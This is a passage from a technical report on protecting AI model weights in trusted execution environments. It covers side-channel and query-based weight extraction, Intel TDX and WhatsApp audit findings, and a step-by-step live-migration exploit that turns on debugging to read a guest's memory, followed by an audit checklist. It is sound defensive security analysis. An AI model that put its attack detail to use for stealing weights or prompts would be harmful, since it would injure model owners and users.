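### Inferring weights from a processor TEE

Other researchers have learned more from models that run on the CPU. The table compares the results from *DNN Latency Sequencing* (Park, Kong and colleagues, 2026), *Activation Functions Considered Harmful* (Spielman, Oswald and colleagues, 2025), and work by Yuan and colleagues.

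| Study | TEE | What the attacker obtained | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | SGX | The model's architecture, with 93.6 to 97.3 percent accuracy | The attacker knows which software library runs the model |
| Spielman and colleagues | SGX | All first-layer weights of a small network with 11 inputs, and some deeper ones | The attacker can choose the exact inputs |
| Yuan and colleagues | AMD SEV | Substitute weights that do a similar job, with 77 to 97 percent accuracy | The attacker can see when encrypted memory changes |

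Park and colleagues single-stepped an enclave and timed each step. Many instructions take about the same time, so it is hard to identify an instruction from a single time. But different types of layer call different functions, and each function produces a recognisable sequence of times. The researchers used these sequences to identify the functions that had run, and from those they inferred the number of layers, their types and settings such as filter sizes. This information is valuable if the design is secret, but it doesn't include the weights.

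Spielman and colleagues recovered weights by exploiting activation functions, the steps that turn each neuron's total into its output. A neuron in the first layer multiplies each input by a weight and adds a constant called the bias. If every input except x is zero, its total is:

z = wx + b

Here w is the weight for that input and b is the bias. Many activation functions then calculate an exponential, and the standard code for this follows different paths depending on the size of the number. A host that single-steps the enclave can see which path the code takes. By adjusting x, the attacker can find the input x₁ at which the path changes. The threshold t₁ is in the public code, so the attacker knows that wx₁ + b = t₁. A second threshold gives another equation, and in this simple case the two together give the weight:

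w = (t₁ − t₂) / (x₁ − x₂)

Either equation then gives the bias. After some calibration, about 20 runs of the network per weight gave an average error below 1 percent, and 55 runs gave more than five correct decimal places.

This approach would be very hard to use on a large language model. At 20 runs per weight, a trillion weights would take 20 trillion runs, and the attack recovered deeper layers only under specific conditions. A customer also can't adjust a language model's input by tiny amounts, because the input is words. On a typical server, the activation functions run on the GPU, where the host can't single-step them. For models that do run on the CPU, developers can prevent the attack by writing activation functions that follow the same path for every input.

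Yuan and colleagues produced weights for a substitute model rather than trying to recover the original weights. When a program writes a value to an address in an SEV guest, the host can see whether the ciphertext changes, and so whether the new value differs from the old one. The weights don't change while the model runs, but its intermediate results do, and those depend on the weights. The researchers trained a second neural network to turn a record of the ciphertext changes into the substitute model's weights.

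The attacker needs to know only what kind of input the victim model takes and whether it sorts inputs into categories or predicts a number. If the number of categories is unknown, the method builds a separate yes-or-no model for each one. That may work for a medical classifier, but Llama 3.2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 128,256. Even if someone could build a substitute model for every token, accuracy on yes-or-no questions wouldn't show that the substitutes could write a coherent reply.

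The paper also focuses on analysing the records and relies on existing tools to collect them. AMD's ciphertext hiding stops a hypervisor from collecting the records, although an interposer may still be able to. If the model runs on a confidential GPU, most of its intermediate results never reach the CPU's memory.

### Models that are only partly inside a TEE

Some attacks that sound like thefts from confidential GPUs actually target models split between a TEE and an ordinary GPU. Developers sometimes split a model this way to protect it on a customer's own device. They keep a small part in the TEE and mathematically disguise the weights on the GPU, because anyone who controls the device can read them.

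*Game of Arrows* (2025) reports that the lightweight methods for disguising weights share a serious weakness. In *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (2026), Saini, Jiang and Liu attack a related shortcut, in which the TEE prepares secret values in advance and reuses them to save time. These results are a good reason not to rely on such disguises. They don't apply directly to GPU-CC, which puts the whole model behind the GPU's firewall and gives the host no disguised weights to study.

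### Has anyone taken a large model from a confidential GPU?

None of these studies extracted the weights of a large model from a confidential VM with GPU-CC. Park and colleagues compare eight attacks that extract models through side channels, including their own. Five of the eight didn't consider a TEE, two targeted SGX and one targeted AMD SEV. Their comparison isn't a complete survey, so it can't establish that nobody has extracted a large model's weights from a confidential VM with GPU-CC.

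The attacks on keys, attestation and guests are a serious concern despite the lack of a full demonstration, because researchers have shown the important steps separately on real hardware. They have read keys from protected memory, forged attestation reports that passed verification and opened an administrator's command line in a guest. An attacker who did any of these on a server holding a model would need no new technique to copy the weights. Inferring a large model's weights from side channels, by contrast, would require a method that works at a far larger scale than any of these studies reached.

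### Extraction by querying the model

An attacker can also try to copy a model by sending it questions and studying the answers. This needs only an ordinary account, so a TEE doesn't prevent it.

One way to take the weights is to calculate them from the model's outputs. Spielman and colleagues cite early work by Tramèr and colleagues that took around 100 queries per parameter and needed the model's output probabilities. At that rate, a model with a trillion parameters would take about 100 trillion queries. Later work treated the problem as code-breaking. Canales-Martínez and colleagues recovered partial information, the sign for each neuron, from an image classifier with 1.2 million parameters in about 30 minutes on one GPU.

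The other approach, called distillation, is to train a new model to imitate the original model's answers. The new model behaves like the original to some degree but has different weights. It also learns only the abilities that the attacker's questions cover.

Yuan and colleagues say that TEEs reduce this risk because protected models return only a final answer, without the probabilities behind it. But the serving software controls what is returned, so a server inside a TEE could return the probabilities too. The useful defences are limits on what each customer can request and monitoring for suspicious patterns of questions. Monitoring that reads the prompts has to run inside the TEE, because the host isn't supposed to see them.

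## What have security reviews and audits found?

Three reviews of Intel TDX since 2023 each found at least one flaw that could have exposed protected guests to the host. Two audits of WhatsApp's AI service, which runs on AMD processors and NVIDIA GPUs, found ways for someone inside Meta to reach users' messages. The reviewers could read source code and question the engineers who wrote it, so they caught many problems before anyone published an attack. But they left out parts of each system, and other researchers have since broken into some of those parts.

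### Three reviews of Intel TDX

Google engineers spent nine months reviewing TDX 1.0 before its release. They considered 81 possible attacks and confirmed 10 security issues (Aktas, Cohen and colleagues, 2023, *Intel Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) Security Review*). The most serious was in the signed Intel program that starts TDX and runs in a highly privileged processor mode. The program mishandled interrupts as it returned control to ordinary software, so untrusted code could run while the processor was still in that mode. An attacker could then undermine the security of every TDX guest on the machine. Intel fixed the 10 issues before the processors went into production, so none has a CVE number.

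Microsoft and Intel then reviewed version 1.5 together. *Technical Report of Joint Security Review by Microsoft and Intel* (Hania, Villard and colleagues, 2024) describes six vulnerabilities. One involved Processor Trace, a feature that writes a log of a program's execution to a chosen place in memory. A host could set this up for its own debuggable guest. The TDX module, the trusted software that manages guests, then switched the feature on too early, while the module itself was still running. The processor would write the log over the module's memory, and a host that controlled the log's contents could take over the module.

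Google reviewed Intel TDX again in 2025, this time version 1.5. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026) reports five vulnerabilities. Intel's announcement of the results, *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* (Valamehr, 2026), reports that the review took five months and lists another 35 weaknesses, bugs and suggestions.

| | Google, 2023 | Microsoft and Intel, 2024 | Google, 2025 |
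|---|---|---|---|
| TDX version | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Duration | Nine months | Four months | Five months |
| Means of testing | Source code and documents only | An emulator that Microsoft wrote | A real TDX machine |
| Confirmed flaws | 10 | 6 | 5 |
| Lesser items | 5 hardening changes | 15 recommendations | 35 |
| Main omissions | Microcode, MCHECK's source code, SGX | MCHECK, SGX | MCHECK's source code, SGX, leaks through memory access patterns |

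The falling number of confirmed flaws doesn't show that TDX became safer, because the teams had different amounts of time and examined different code.

The reviews' omissions matter more than their findings. None of the three teams reviewed the source code of MCHECK, an Intel program that checks the machine's configuration before TDX starts and that Intel delivers in encrypted form. They also left out the SGX enclave that signs a TDX guest's attestation report. Researchers have extracted keys from Intel's signing system at least twice, in ÆPIC Leak and TEE.fail. The 2025 team also excluded leaks through memory access patterns, which TDXRay used to recover users' prompts.

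### Forging attestation through migration

Two of the three reviews found serious flaws in live migration, the process of moving a running virtual machine between servers. Cloud providers use it to repair or update a server without interrupting customers for long. The hypervisor normally copies the machine's memory, but it can't read a TDX guest's memory, so Intel added migration functions to the TDX module in version 1.5.

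The module encrypts the guest's memory and settings, the hypervisor sends the ciphertext to the other server, and the module there decrypts it. On each server, a helper called the migration guest checks the other side and exchanges the encryption keys.

Hania and colleagues found that a host could use this process to forge attestation. The settings transferred with a guest include the data the module later uses to build its attestation report. A host could create a guest and a migration guest that it controlled, so it would hold the encryption key. It could then export the guest, edit the attestation data to match a customer's guest, and import the result. The module would sign a report describing the customer's software, which would be enough to obtain the data key.

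The import function also failed to check that a guest was allowed to migrate, so a host could impersonate a guest whose owner had turned migration off. Intel prevented the forgery by making the module record the destination's migration guest where imported data can't overwrite it.

### CVE-2025-30513: turning on debugging during migration

Swidowski and colleagues found another way to abuse migration, this time against a genuine guest that had already passed attestation and received its secrets. The attack makes the guest debuggable. TDX gives the host full access to a debuggable guest's memory, which helps developers but exposes any secrets the guest holds.

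The module stores this setting as one bit in the guest's attributes. Another bit controls migration, and a guest isn't supposed to have both switched on. The module checks this rule during the import, but a hostile destination host could change the attributes after the check:

1. The host starts to import the guest's fixed settings. The module checks the attributes and stores them, with migration on and debugging off.
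2. The import takes time, so the module pauses if an interrupt is waiting and returns control to the host. The host sends a stream of interrupts to make this happen. The module still lists the guest as uninitialised, because it updates that entry only at the end of the import.
3. The host calls a different function, which normally sets up a new guest. The module allows the call because it lists the guest as uninitialised. The host requests debugging on and migration off, which is valid for a new guest, but deliberately makes a later setting invalid.
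4. The function stores the new attributes, reaches the invalid setting and stops with an error. It doesn't restore the old attributes.
5. The host resumes the import. The module continues from where it paused and doesn't check the attributes again.

The attack depends on the error in step 4. If the call had succeeded, the module would have marked the guest as initialised and would not have continued the import.

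Once debugging is on, the host can get the key that decrypts the incoming migration data from the module. It can then read everything the source server sends, including the guest's memory. Swidowski and colleagues stole this key on a real machine, which acted as both source and destination.

The attack also resets the guest's processor count to zero, which prevents the host from importing the guest's virtual processors. But the host can use the decrypted data to build another guest, or search it for credentials and disk keys. The host can also start a migration within a single server, leave it unfinished, and read the original guest's memory while that guest runs.

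For a model server, the attack would expose the data key and any weights in the processor's memory. Migration is designed to move a guest's whole memory, so the host would not be limited by the speed of a side channel. The Fabricked attack on AMD processors had a similar result, because it also turned on debug mode after attestation.

Intel (2026) scored the flaw 7.9 out of 10 on the older version of the standard severity scale and 8.4 on the newer one. The fix adds a state that blocks the ordinary set-up function once an import has begun. The flaw affects only guests that allow migration. A guest's attestation report shows whether it allows migration, so a key server can refuse guests that do. Google had never enabled live migration for its customers' TDX guests.

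### Which flaws get a CVE number

The other four vulnerabilities from 2025 expose the TDX module's own memory. In CVE-2025-32007, the import code subtracts one size from another without checking for a negative result. A negative result wraps around to a huge number, and the module reads up to 8 kilobytes past the end of the data. A host must control a migration guest to exploit this. The other three flaws involve speculative execution, in which the processor executes instructions based on a guess and leaves traces in the cache.

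Google's team also found a second subtraction error in the same import code, which leaks similar data, including the random value that protects the module's stack from tampering. Intel fixed the error in the updated module but didn't give it a CVE number, because the leak is confined to the module's stacks and Intel treats the protections weakened by the leak as extra layers of defense. Two bugs that let a host shut TDX down also got no number, because Intel's threat model doesn't include a guarantee of availability, although Intel has given numbers to other flaws that affect only availability. An owner who follows only CVE numbers will therefore miss some flaws that could help an attacker.

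Swidowski and colleagues list 11 lesser bugs, compared with Valamehr's 35 items. The totals probably differ because several of the 11 entries cover the same mistake in many functions, and the list leaves out Google's wider recommendations.

### The use of AI in the 2025 review

Google's team used Gemini models to search for speculative-execution flaws. The module's source code was slightly too large for Gemini 2.5 Pro to process at once, so the researchers gave the model one function at a time, with the code it depended on and the relevant documentation. A faster model summarised the answers.

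Gemini examined 97 functions in about five hours and produced roughly 200 reports. Almost half were duplicates. In others, Gemini had misunderstood the threat model and reported leaks of memory that the host could already read. The researchers spent about three days reducing the list to 16 plausible flaws:

- Intel had already fixed nine.
- Five were new, and Intel assigned them three CVE numbers.
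- Two would be exploitable only on different hardware.

Three of the five published vulnerabilities therefore came from this search, and these three have the lowest scores, at 4.1 each. The researchers don't credit Gemini with finding CVE-2025-30513.

Gemini was less efficient at finding memory and logic errors. It sometimes missed a bounds check just before the line it reported. Many of its incorrect reports were plausible enough to take a human expert a long time to reject. The team had separate Gemini sessions check each report because a session rarely reversed its own findings.

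The search still did better than Frama-C, an established tool for checking C code, whose memory-safety warnings all proved false. These results are from a 2025 model, and newer models may well find more. Intel publishes the module's source code, so attackers can run the same kind of search.

### Fixes, delays and new flaws

Intel released the fixes for Google's findings between September and December 2025 and announced the flaws on 10 February 2026. It planned to wait until after the announcement to start the TCB recovery, which lets a key server recognise machines without the fixes. Cloud providers need months to test an update to such a privileged program, and their customers need time to change their attestation rules. In the meantime, a key server that relied only on the status Intel reported would probably have accepted vulnerable machines.

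If the provider updates a server's microcode while a guest is running, the guest's attestation report doesn't change until the signing enclave restarts, and the guest isn't told when to request a new report. Swidowski and colleagues conclude that customers have to trust the provider to install updates promptly.

On 11 August 2026, Intel (2026) announced three more flaws in the TDX module. The most serious, rated 7.0 out of 10 for severity, could expose data and give an attacker extra privileges. The flaws affect versions up to 1.5.28 on fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and up to 2.0.16 on Xeon 6. Versions 1.5.24, 1.5.25 and 2.0.14 contained the fixes for Google's findings, so an owner who required only those versions was still exposed to the new flaws. Intel's employees found the new flaws, which suggests that the company is still reviewing the module. The advisory describes them too briefly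 to tell whether the earlier reviewers could have caught them.

Flaws keep appearing partly because the module keeps growing. Version 1.5 added 34,862 lines of code to version 1.0, about 8,000 of them tables of settings. The code for a new feature is present even on machines that don't use it. With CVE-2025-32007, for example, a host can reach the import code by creating its own migratable guest. Swidowski and colleagues want Intel to add switches that turn features off for the whole machine, and to show those switches' settings in the attestation report. They also recommend rewriting the module in a language such as Rust, which prevents most memory errors.

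### Two audits of WhatsApp's AI service

A platform can work as designed and still fail to protect a service that uses it incorrectly. Meta hired two security companies to look for such mistakes in Private Processing.

Six Trail of Bits consultants spent a total of 12 person-weeks in February 2025 reading source code, running the guests under modified hypervisors, and feeding random data to the interfaces between host and guest. *Security and Privacy Assessment* (Bakos Lang, Bottinelli and colleagues, 2025) describes a separate review by NCC Group, which consisted mainly of reading source code. It took 115 person-days in the first half of 2025, about twice the effort of the Trail of Bits review.

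Trail of Bits' *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (2025) lists 28 findings, of which it rates eight as high severity:

| High-severity finding | What could go wrong | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| The guest loaded environment variables after measurement | An insider could make the guest run other code | Fixed |
| The phone trusted the patch level that the firmware reported | Vulnerable firmware could pass as up to date | Fixed |
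| Attestation reports had no proof of freshness | An attacker could reuse a report from one compromised guest | Fixed |
| Measurement didn't cover the ACPI tables | The host could run its own code in the guest | Fixed |
| The public log didn't enforce its separate categories | Outsiders might not find every image that handles messages | Fixed |
| Attestation wasn't tied to Meta's own machines | A signing key from any suitable AMD processor could be enough | At least partly fixed |
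| Outsiders couldn't rebuild the guest image | They couldn't easily verify what it does | At least partly fixed |
| The model servers didn't check the GPU's attestation | A server might send messages to an unprotected GPU | At least partly fixed |

According to Hess and colleagues, Meta fully fixed 16 of the 28 findings, partly fixed four and left eight unfixed, all of low or informational severity. It fully fixed six of the eight high-severity findings and partly fixed the other two. Of the eight, it fully fixed the first five in the table but only one of the last three.

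In February 2025 the model servers did not verify the GPU before using it, although Meta's white paper says that guests do. Hess and colleagues recommended another review once Meta had finished building the check.

### Three mistakes in attestation

Meta's guest loaded environment variables from a configuration file after the hardware had computed the launch digest. One of them, LD_PRELOAD, makes Linux load a chosen library into each program that starts. A malicious insider could have pointed it at a library that copied every message to another server. The digest would have stayed the same, so users' phones would have accepted the guest. Meta now allows only certain characters in the variables and rejects dangerous ones such as LD_PRELOAD. This is weaker than measuring the file, because Meta has to anticipate every harmful variable.

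The second mistake was to trust the firmware version in AMD's attestation report. WhatsApp's app compared this version with a minimum, but the firmware itself produces the report, so an attacker who had compromised old firmware could make it report a newer version. AMD's certificate for the processor's signing key also contains the version, in a form that the firmware can't forge, and the app now checks that certificate. A model owner's key server needs the same check if it enforces minimum firmware versions, for example to exclude processors vulnerable to Fabricked.

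Because the attestation reports had no proof of freshness, an attacker who briefly broke into one guest could have impersonated it indefinitely. They could have saved its report and the keys for its encrypted connections, then run a fake server anywhere and presented the saved report to each phone that connected. Meta's fix puts a random number from the phone's connection request into each report, so an old report no longer matches. Without such a number, an attacker with a guest's private key and an old report could also request the data key from a model owner's key server.

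Trail of Bits says Meta would have discovered many of the reported problems if it had tested what happens when a component misbehaves. Ordinary tests check that a correct report is accepted, and code with any of these three mistakes would still accept one.

### What each WhatsApp audit caught

NCC Group reported 21 findings. Bakos Lang and colleagues describe three as the most notable:

- The guest activated every network card that the hypervisor gave it, including ones it didn't need. Private data could have left through an extra card.
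- The phone checked that a guest's image was in the public log but not how recent the proof was. An attacker could have kept using an old image with known flaws.
- Meta supplied the keys that phones use to send requests through an anonymising relay. It could have given users malicious keys, which would have threatened their privacy and let Meta single people out.

Meta fixed all three. Of the 21 findings, it fixed 16, accepted the risk of four and postponed one.

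NCC Group and Trail of Bits both warned about the relay's keys, the length of messages and the need to verify which processors belong to Meta. They sometimes disagreed about severity. NCC Group listed the old images among its top three findings, whereas Trail of Bits rated a very similar finding, that entries in the public log never expire, as informational.

One of Trail of Bits' medium-severity findings concerns unnecessary I/O ports, but none concerns extra network cards, so it seems to have missed a real way out of the guest. It is harder to tell whether NCC Group missed problems that Trail of Bits found. NCC Group's most notable findings don't include the environment variables or the ACPI tables, but Meta was still changing the system during the review. NCC Group reviewed the patched Stage0 bootloader, which is Meta's fix for the ACPI tables, so at least that problem may have been gone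 by then.

Both teams may have underestimated attacks that later became easier. Trail of Bits noted that tokenization might leak messages through the cache, but rated this as informational. TDXRay has since recovered most of a prompt's text in this way, though on Intel processors, whereas WhatsApp uses AMD processors. NCC Group judged physical attacks on the processor improbable, partly because they need custom tools and expert knowledge. TEE.fail later described attack equipment built for under $1,000. NCC Group's conclusion also assumed that phones accept only Meta's own processors, and this restriction would still block keys extracted from other processors.

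### Code that the reviewers couldn't check

In all of these examinations, the reviewers trusted some components without checking them. Aktas and colleagues acknowledge this about their TDX review, for which they had no access to microcode or low-level hardware documentation. Both WhatsApp audits excluded AMD's and NVIDIA's firmware, so neither could have been expected to find the flaw behind Fabricked, which let an attacker forge the kind of attestation report that Meta's checks rely on.

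Less is known about the GPU. Its firmware is closed, and the scan of the H100's control registers couldn't show what most of the readable fields mean.

A clean result is therefore good evidence only about the version of the code that the reviewers read, and even there they can miss flaws. Microsoft and Intel's four-month review focused partly on live migration, yet Google still found a way to read a whole guest through it in 2025. When a reviewer demonstrates a flaw on real hardware, as Google did with CVE-2025-30513, the result is more dependable because accepting it doesn't require trusting the reviewer's thoroughness.

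The companies under review also had some control over the process. Intel decided which bugs counted as vulnerabilities and when to announce them, and Meta paid for both WhatsApp audits. There's little sign that this influence hid the main problems, since the published reports contain plenty of embarrassing detail, but it makes vulnerability counts a poor way to compare platforms.

The WhatsApp auditors examined whether Meta could read users' messages, not whether the model weights were protected, since Meta already owns them. Their findings on measurement and attestation apply equally to a server that holds someone else's model, but they didn't set out to test whether a key server would refuse to release the weights' key to the wrong machine.

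## What should a threat model and an audit for hosted weights cover?

A threat model sets out who might attack a system, what they can already do, and which attacks the defences are meant to stop. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA all exclude some attacks from what their TEEs are meant to withstand, and researchers have since carried out several of them. A threat model for valuable hosted weights should start with the excluded attacks, because no supplier has promised to deal with them.

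### What the vendors leave out

AMD is the most explicit about what its protection excludes. Its white paper on SEV-SNP (AMD, 2020) states that side-channel attacks on the processor's data structures are "not specifically prevented by any hardware means". SEV-SNP also doesn't protect against fingerprinting, in which the host watches a guest's memory accesses or performance counters to work out what code the guest is running. AMD's reason is that the data is usually more sensitive than the code. For example, a host could learn which database program a customer uses without learning what is in the database.

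This reasoning assumes that access patterns reveal only code, but they can also reveal data. The TDXRay attack used them to recover prompts from an Intel guest's tokenizer.

AMD has kept to its position. In February 2026, it replied to Zhang and colleagues that the techniques in their SNPeek toolkit were "already known, documented, and out of scope behaviors". It gives the same answer in *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* about the controls that providers use to divide cache and memory bandwidth among customers. AMD has also added ciphertext hiding and a feature that addresses leaks through performance counters to its Zen 5 processors, but neither stops the host from tracking page accesses.

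Intel's position is less clear. Hornetz and colleagues say that Intel's threat model for TDX explicitly excludes microarchitectural side channels, which are leaks through caches and other internal parts of the processor. Intel's reply to them is less direct, saying that this type of attack "can be mitigated in software inside the TEE" if developers follow Intel's guidance. Intel does defend against some side channels. Kodalapura, who leads a team of security researchers at Intel, reports that his colleagues found single-stepping to be possible during TDX's design, and that Intel built a countermeasure. But his list of TDX's main security objectives doesn't mention side channels, so an owner should treat such countermeasures as extra protection.

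NVIDIA's *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* (Nertney, 2023) puts "Sophisticated Physical attacks" and "Denial of Service attacks" out of scope. Denial of service is excluded because no software can stop a hypervisor from cutting a guest's network or a GPU's power. As an example of a sophisticated attack, Gu and colleagues describe opening the chip package to probe its internal connections, which they note would probably destroy the chip.

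The vendors differ on which physical attacks they cover. Kodalapura says that Intel's TDX protects against "simple" ones, such as memory probing. Nertney's NVIDIA paper lists preventing interposers on PCIe and DDR memory from leaking data or code as a goal. Yet Intel and AMD treat TEE.fail, which used a DDR interposer, as out of scope. AMD justified the exclusion in 2020 by calling such attacks "very complex", but that is harder to defend now that researchers have built the equipment cheaply. NVIDIA can't meet its goal alone because the DDR memory belongs to the CPU, and someone who read only its paper would wrongly think the owner of the weights was protected. A threat model should therefore name the attacks it covers, such as those using a device on the memory bus, and avoid words like "basic" and "sophisticated".

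Intel and AMD advise developers to write code whose memory accesses don't depend on secrets. This is realistic for a cryptographic library, which is small and has expert maintainers, but much harder for a model server, which combines many large packages written for speed. Zhang and colleagues object that the vendors have shifted responsibility to developers, who have only narrow or slow defences and no systematic way to measure what leaks. SNPeek and TDXRay partly answer the complaint about measurement, since anyone can now use them to trace a guest, but the complaint about defences still stands for most programs.

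### From whom must the weights be kept?

RAND's 2024 report *Securing AI Model Weights*, by Nevo and colleagues, is the usual starting point. It sorts attacks by the skill and resources behind them and defines a security level for each class.

| Security level | Attack it should withstand | Rough scale of the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur attempts | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
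| 2 | Opportunistic attempts by professionals | One expert, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

A threat model for hosted weights has to specify both how much effort an attacker can make and what the attacker already controls. RAND's levels describe the first, but a TEE's guarantees depend more on the second. For example, an amateur could afford the equipment used in TEE.fail, but the attack also took expertise and physical access to a server.

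An outside intruder starts with control of neither the host nor the guest. The TEE still protects the weights if the intruder breaks into the host, but not if the intruder exploits a bug in the serving software, which runs inside the TEE. Meta prepares for such an exploit by running the serving software in a container with few routes out of the guest.

A cloud administrator already controls the host. TEEs are designed to protect against an attacker with this control, and most of the attacks on interrupts, device inputs and memory mappings assume one.

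A laboratory insider who can change the serving software, or the list of digests that the key server accepts, can have the weights delivered to a program of their choice without attacking the TEE. Meta builds its guest images in restricted environments that record where each part came from, and it requires several people to review changes. An owner protecting weights needs the same review for changes to the key server's policy.

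A state with physical access is the hardest case, because all three vendors exclude at least some of the attacks it could carry out. Meta relies on guards and other data-centre controls, and also routes requests anonymously so that an attacker can't choose which server handles a particular person's messages. Anonymous routing doesn't protect weights, because every server that runs the model holds the same ones and a thief can attack whichever machine is easiest to reach. Meta also treats collusion with its hardware vendors as out of scope, and an owner worried about states should be wary of adopting that assumption.

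### How the laboratories' designs compare

Published designs from AI companies differ in which of these attackers they address. Meta's design aims to protect messages, not weights, from its own insiders. The reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic covers both and can exclude the cloud provider. Anthropic's research version could stop an insider or an intruder inside a virtual machine, but not a cloud administrator, because its security depends on the hypervisor.

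OpenAI's *Reimagining secure infrastructure for advanced AI*, also from 2024, proposes that weights stay encrypted until they are loaded on the GPU, and that owners encrypt them for particular GPUs. This would be an improvement because the guest would no longer handle plaintext weights. But in the arrangement available on the H100, the guest decrypts the weights and re-encrypts them for the GPU, so an audit of an existing server has to cover the guest.

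### What AI changes about the attackers

The best evidence that AI models can find vulnerabilities in TEEs is Google's 2025 review of TDX. Gemini models found real vulnerabilities there, but only the less severe ones, and people sorted the reports. AI models have improved since then.

AI can supply some of the expertise that an attacker lacks. It can't supply a technician's access to a server room, and it may or may not help someone gain control of a host. So it probably helps cloud administrators and intruders who have already taken over a host the most, because they have access but may lack the skill to use it. Owners of model weights should not assume that only a state could exploit a flaw in the TDX module. A company that lets AI agents administer its servers should also treat those agents as insiders, with the same limits on what any one of them can approve.

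### List every interface

Suppose an owner rents a server with an Intel Xeon 6 processor, one TDX guest and one H100, and runs the key server on its own premises. The owner wants to protect the weights from outside intruders and the provider's administrators, and relies on the data centre's guards to stop physical attacks.

The audit starts with a list of everything that crosses the boundary between guest and host. The Linux kernel documentation lists the interfaces and the threats to check for at each one: altered boot images, interference with data on its way to a device, and malformed or malicious input.

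Intel's guest hardening documentation adds topics that are easy to forget, including randomness, timers and what happens when the kernel crashes. In its security specification, *Intel® Trust Domain Extension Linux Guest Kernel Security Specification*, Kleen and Reshetova assume that the host runs KVM and QEMU, so a provider with another hypervisor needs its own analysis. They also leave out attacks through kernel printing and debugging routines that take values from the host, so the auditor should add those.

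The list also has to include data that the guest sends out on purpose. Meta's guests export logs, counters and crash reports, and send web searches in plaintext to servers outside the TEE. Meta allows unrestricted log export during a set-up phase, which ends once the guest has generated its connection keys and linked them to an attestation report. A server with secret weights would have to stop unrestricted log export before it requests the data key, or an error message could leak the key.

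Besides BAR0, the GPU's interfaces include the board management controller, a small separate computer that technicians use to manage a server remotely. Nertney warns that this controller normally has full access to the machine. In confidential mode, the H100 is supposed to limit the controller to basic information about the card's health.

### Remove what the server doesn't need

Each interface the owner removes is one fewer to check. Meta's guest, for example, loads no extra kernel modules except the GPU drivers. It has no ordinary network interface and exchanges traffic through a few controlled connections to the host. Remote logins and console access are disabled. One of the two channels for receiving files from the host closes before the guest accepts any request.

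The TDX guest in the example can follow all of this. It also doesn't need live migration, since the owner can start a new copy on another server. Turning migration off in the guest's settings removes the route that Google's reviewers used to make a running guest debuggable. The guest doesn't need support for 32-bit programs, and it doesn't need a writable disk if it fetches the encrypted weights at each start. The GPU should be in full confidential mode, not development mode.

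### Measure or validate what remains

For each remaining input, the auditor records whether a measurement covers it or the guest validates it on arrival. An input with neither check is a finding, even if no one knows how to exploit it.

Some choices make the check easier. Meta stores its models in a format that contains only numbers, so loading a file can't run code hidden in it. Its guest accepts only the GPU firmware versions that Meta uses in its data centres, rather than every version NVIDIA has signed.

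Inputs that change need testing as well as code review. Intel's developers used fuzzing, which feeds a program large amounts of malformed data, on the interfaces that TDX guests expose to the hypervisor. In the example, the GPU driver and the connection to the host deserve most of this effort because the server can't work without them. The auditor should also test that the key server refuses an attestation report that is old, comes from an unknown processor, or shows debugging or migration turned on.

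### Scan the readable registers

The audit method comes from two published scans, the one that led Borrello and colleagues to discover ÆPIC Leak and Gu and colleagues' scan of the H100's BAR0 window.

Intel lists Xeon 6 as unaffected by ÆPIC Leak, but a scan of undefined registers takes only hours and could find a similar, unreported flaw. The auditor should run it on a test machine of the same model, since reading these registers can crash a computer.

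On the GPU, the auditor can repeat the scan while the card is idle, while it loads weights, and while it processes prompts. The auditor can then ask NVIDIA to explain any field that changes with the model or the prompt. The auditor would need to test writes to the registers separately.

### Trace the real workload

TDXRay suits this step because it runs on the host and needs no changes to the guest. Hornetz and colleagues tested it on a Xeon 6 processor with version 2.0 of the TDX module. SNPeek does a similar job for AMD guests and includes statistical tools for estimating how much a trace reveals.

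The auditor runs the server with two different secrets, keeps everything else the same, and compares the traces. If they differ consistently, the host can learn something about the secret. For the server in the example, three comparisons matter:

| Secret | What changes between runs | What a consistent difference would mean |
|---|---|---|
| Data key | The key and the matching encrypted file | The decryption code leaks information about the key |
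| Weights | Their values, with the same model architecture | Loading or running the model leaks information about the weights |
| Prompt | The text, with the same length | The tokenizer or another program leaks the prompt |

In the second comparison, different weights produce different replies, so the step that turns tokens back into text would access different memory. The auditor has to force the same reply or stop the trace before that step.

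The third comparison will almost certainly reveal a leak if the server uses an ordinary tokenizer. The leak doesn't endanger the weights, but it matters if the owner has also promised its users privacy.

A clean trace is evidence only about the channels that the tool records. TDXRay can't record activity inside the GPU. To cover the link to the GPU, the auditor needs to search the staging buffers for known weights and prompts while the model runs.

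### Require patch levels through attestation

AMD writes in its slides on SEV-SNP that attestation "delays and delegates" the decision whether to trust a guest. The hardware reports what is running, and the guest's owner decides whether that is good enough. If the owner accepts any genuine report, nobody has checked whether the running software should be trusted.

Meta's phones have minimum firmware versions built in. When a phone connects, it sends these minimums to the service. The service then checks other servers against either the phone's minimums or its own, whichever are stricter, so an outdated phone can't weaken the check.

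In the example, the key server should require:

- a TDX module newer than 2.0.16, the last version affected on Xeon 6 by the flaws that Intel announced in August 2026
- current microcode and a current signing enclave
- debugging and migration turned off
- a processor on the owner's list of rented machines
- a fresh random number in the report
- an H100 in full confidential mode, with firmware that the owner has approved

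The owner should set these minimums itself. Intel's own "up to date" status can lag months behind a fix.

NVIDIA describes attestation as typically happening once, at startup, after which a guest can receive the model's decryption key. A guest that passes in January could therefore still be running in June on firmware with a known flaw. Meta reboots all its guests regularly. The owner in the example can do the same, so that each server must pass the current policy before it gets the key again.

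The owner can have the GPU's report checked by NVIDIA's online service or check it locally. The online service can look up revoked certificates, but it makes the key server depend on NVIDIA. Nertney describes local checking for isolated networks and warns that its revocation data may be stale. An owner that checks locally should set a maximum age for that data.

### Record the leaks that the owner accepts

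No server will pass every test, so the audit should end with a list of known weaknesses and a decision on each. Meta's white paper does some of this, by naming gaps in the hardware's protection and explaining what Meta relies on instead. A list for the example might look like this:

| Weakness | What it could expose | Decision | Reason to look again |
|---|---|---|---|
| The host can withhold power, processor time or network access | Nothing secret, but the service stops | Accept | The service becomes critical |
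| Size and timing of transfers to the GPU | Activity, and perhaps reply length | Accept for weights | Trusted I/O becomes available |
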